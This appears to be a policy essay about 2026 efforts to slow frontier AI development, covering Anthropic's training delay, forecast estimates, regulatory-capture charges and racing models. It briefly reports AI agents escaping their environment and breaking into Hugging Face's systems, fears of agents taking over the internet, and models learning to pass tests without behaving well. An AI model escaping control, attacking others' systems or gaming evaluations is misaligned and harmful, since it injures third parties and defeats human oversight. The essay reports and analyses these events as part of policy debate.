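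*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal means of slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Few people know that pressure better than the signers, but the belief is also convenient for them because it lets them blame others for their own speed. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing this research voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

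### After the Hugging Face incident

That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully.

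These slowdowns contradict the simplest version of the claim, since each company held back some training without any law requiring the others to do the same. But the slowdowns were partial. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, and within days it revealed that a stronger unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote the same week that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, thought neither company was acting responsibly.

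On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside companies, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

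Dario Amodei's rivals answered his proposal within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had opposed slowing down two days before.

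Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls. None of the four endorsers said how much their company would slow down. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

### What a six-week delay delays

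On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

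As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of it by launching its next model six weeks late.

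The AI Futures Project got a much smaller number when it estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

The delay can be so small because research continues while the big training run is postponed. Staff can keep experimenting and improving their methods with the models they already have, and the run can use whatever they learn by January. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of having the new model as a research assistant. If that assistant would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), getting it 42 days late would set progress back by about 2.5 days. Moving 100 people off capabilities work may slow Anthropic further.

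A waiting period causes more delay than a single late run because it applies again to every new model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for the first two milestones. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same project's forecasting model, so its figures are not an independent check.

| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
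|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. The delays are again modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day rule would gain about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped in September to gain an extra year or two for alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

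METR estimated that, before the delay, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a delay of a few days or weeks, its pace is still well above that of 2025.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had listed them on 19 November, raising $81 billion. One day's trading proves little, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will abandon any developer that slows down. Investors may also have seen that Anthropic was giving up little.

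So competition did not prevent developers from slowing down in 2026. It may have limited how much they slowed, since Amodei judged the delay by how close his rivals were, and every voluntary measure was small, partial or easy to reverse. Another explanation is that the executives didn't think more was needed. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, and someone who believes that might choose a short delay even without rivals. A better test would be whether a company that thought it needed a year's delay would take it.

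### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has made the charge repeatedly. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, writing that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". After Anthropic announced its delay and proposed legislation, he still called the proposals regulatory capture.

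Sacks's argument is about fixed costs. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators. He also wants it to limit how soon a new model can help build the next, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. If the paperwork and tests cost $10 million per model, for example, they would take 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion, but half of sales for a start-up that sells $20 million. Sacks says the burden would be unworkable for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building.

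That is a good objection to rules for all AI, but Amodei proposes them for frontier companies, and a custom model that sorts a firm's invoices is nowhere near the frontier. The law would need careful drafting, because it could easily cover businesses that modify a frontier model. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That may be true, but extending the rules to small models would make Sacks's complaint about costs much stronger.

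Some of Amodei's other positions don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a lenient national law that overrode the states and protected anyone who complied with it from lawsuits.

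Sacks prefers to rely on liability and told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe's strict product-liability rules take effect on 9 December. Relying on lawsuits means that no official has to approve each model, but Askell and colleagues argued that lawsuits may not deter the largest disasters. Sacks is less worried about such disasters than Amodei is. He told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

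### Suspicion of commercial motives

Other critics suspect the executives want a slowdown for business reasons. Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, quotes the journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who thinks that the big companies may hope to stop lesser American rivals from catching up, and that OpenAI could save money on research. The writer Corey Doctorow thinks the industry and the press may be exaggerating how dangerous the recent hacking by AI agents was. Karpf accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei made his appeal while leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself.

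If every company cut its research spending together, none would lose ground and all would save money. But the savings don't explain why companies that were behind, as Musk's was, would agree to a rule that kept them there. Bueno de Mesquita suggested that even a sincere executive might keep racing while asking for a binding rule, so we can't tell from the request alone who is sincere.

How companies respond to proposed laws is more informative. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accuses technology companies of calling for regulation while paying lobbyists to fight it, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If he is right, this is good evidence that OpenAI's calls for regulation are insincere, but it fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture, since a company hoping to burden its smaller rivals with audits would have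 welcomed the bills.

### When self-interest is enough

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine whether profit-seeking firms would ever slow down without government intervention. The two firms in this model can pause and restart whenever they like, unlike those in their model of mutual stopping. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk remains during a pause, until safety research catches up.

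Suppose two firms are tied with each other and level with safety research, which advances at half their top speed. Suppose also that getting ahead of it brings a constant yearly chance of disaster. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, and if both keep pace with safety research, profits grow by 5%. Racing then pays them less than keeping pace once the chance of disaster exceeds about 5% a year. If safety research moved at 80% of top speed, keeping pace would lower growth by only 2 percentage points, and the threshold would fall to about 2%.

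Above that threshold, at intermediate levels of danger, the firms face a stag hunt, in which each slows down if it expects its rival to slow down and races if it expects its rival to race. Racing stops being a possible outcome only when the danger is high. Faster safety research helps, but a race remains possible even if that research almost keeps up with the firms.

The belief that "someone else will build it anyway" can therefore be self-fulfilling. When the danger is intermediate, whether it is true depends on whether everyone believes it, so public endorsements like those of 12 September could do some good even without a contract. When the danger is low, it is true whatever people believe. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would consider outrageous.

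### Verification, antitrust law and rivals abroad

Pacing is harder to sustain in this model when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models in-house, so their situation is roughly similar.

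Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside companies with about the same access as employees, as banking supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators in this way. They could probably confirm that a company had postponed a large training run, but it would be much harder to confirm that a model was safe enough to continue. Cotra says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model behaves well or has only learned to pass the tests.

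Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards. Inspectors can measure computing power, but people will argue about whether safeguards are adequate. He still thinks the government should be able to block models, because it would weigh the public's interests better than the companies would.

American antitrust law is a further obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, because doing so raises prices. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to hold back their next models until the summer, a court might treat them like two manufacturers agreeing to cut production, whatever their reasons. Each company can lawfully slow down on its own, and an agreement to share a way of monitoring AI agents would be easier to defend than one about release dates. Amodei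 acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Critics oppose giving the companies that permission. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) responds, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". They have a point, since executives who may lawfully meet to discuss the pace of research could also discuss prices. A law that set the same limits for every frontier developer would remove most of the need for a private agreement, and it would bind companies that had refused to sign one. It would also leave the decision to legislators, which partly answers Karpf's objection.

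No American law binds developers in China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei takes the milder view that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead, which would allow some slowing even if Bessent is right about China. American companies with a six-month lead could give up three months of it and still be ahead, provided they all slowed down together.

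Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead would last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Sutskever, who signed the July letter as head of Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

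The US and Chinese governments have made a small start on cooperation. Amodei's November essay welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could warn each government about the other's accidents, but neither could use it to check how fast the other's companies were developing AI.
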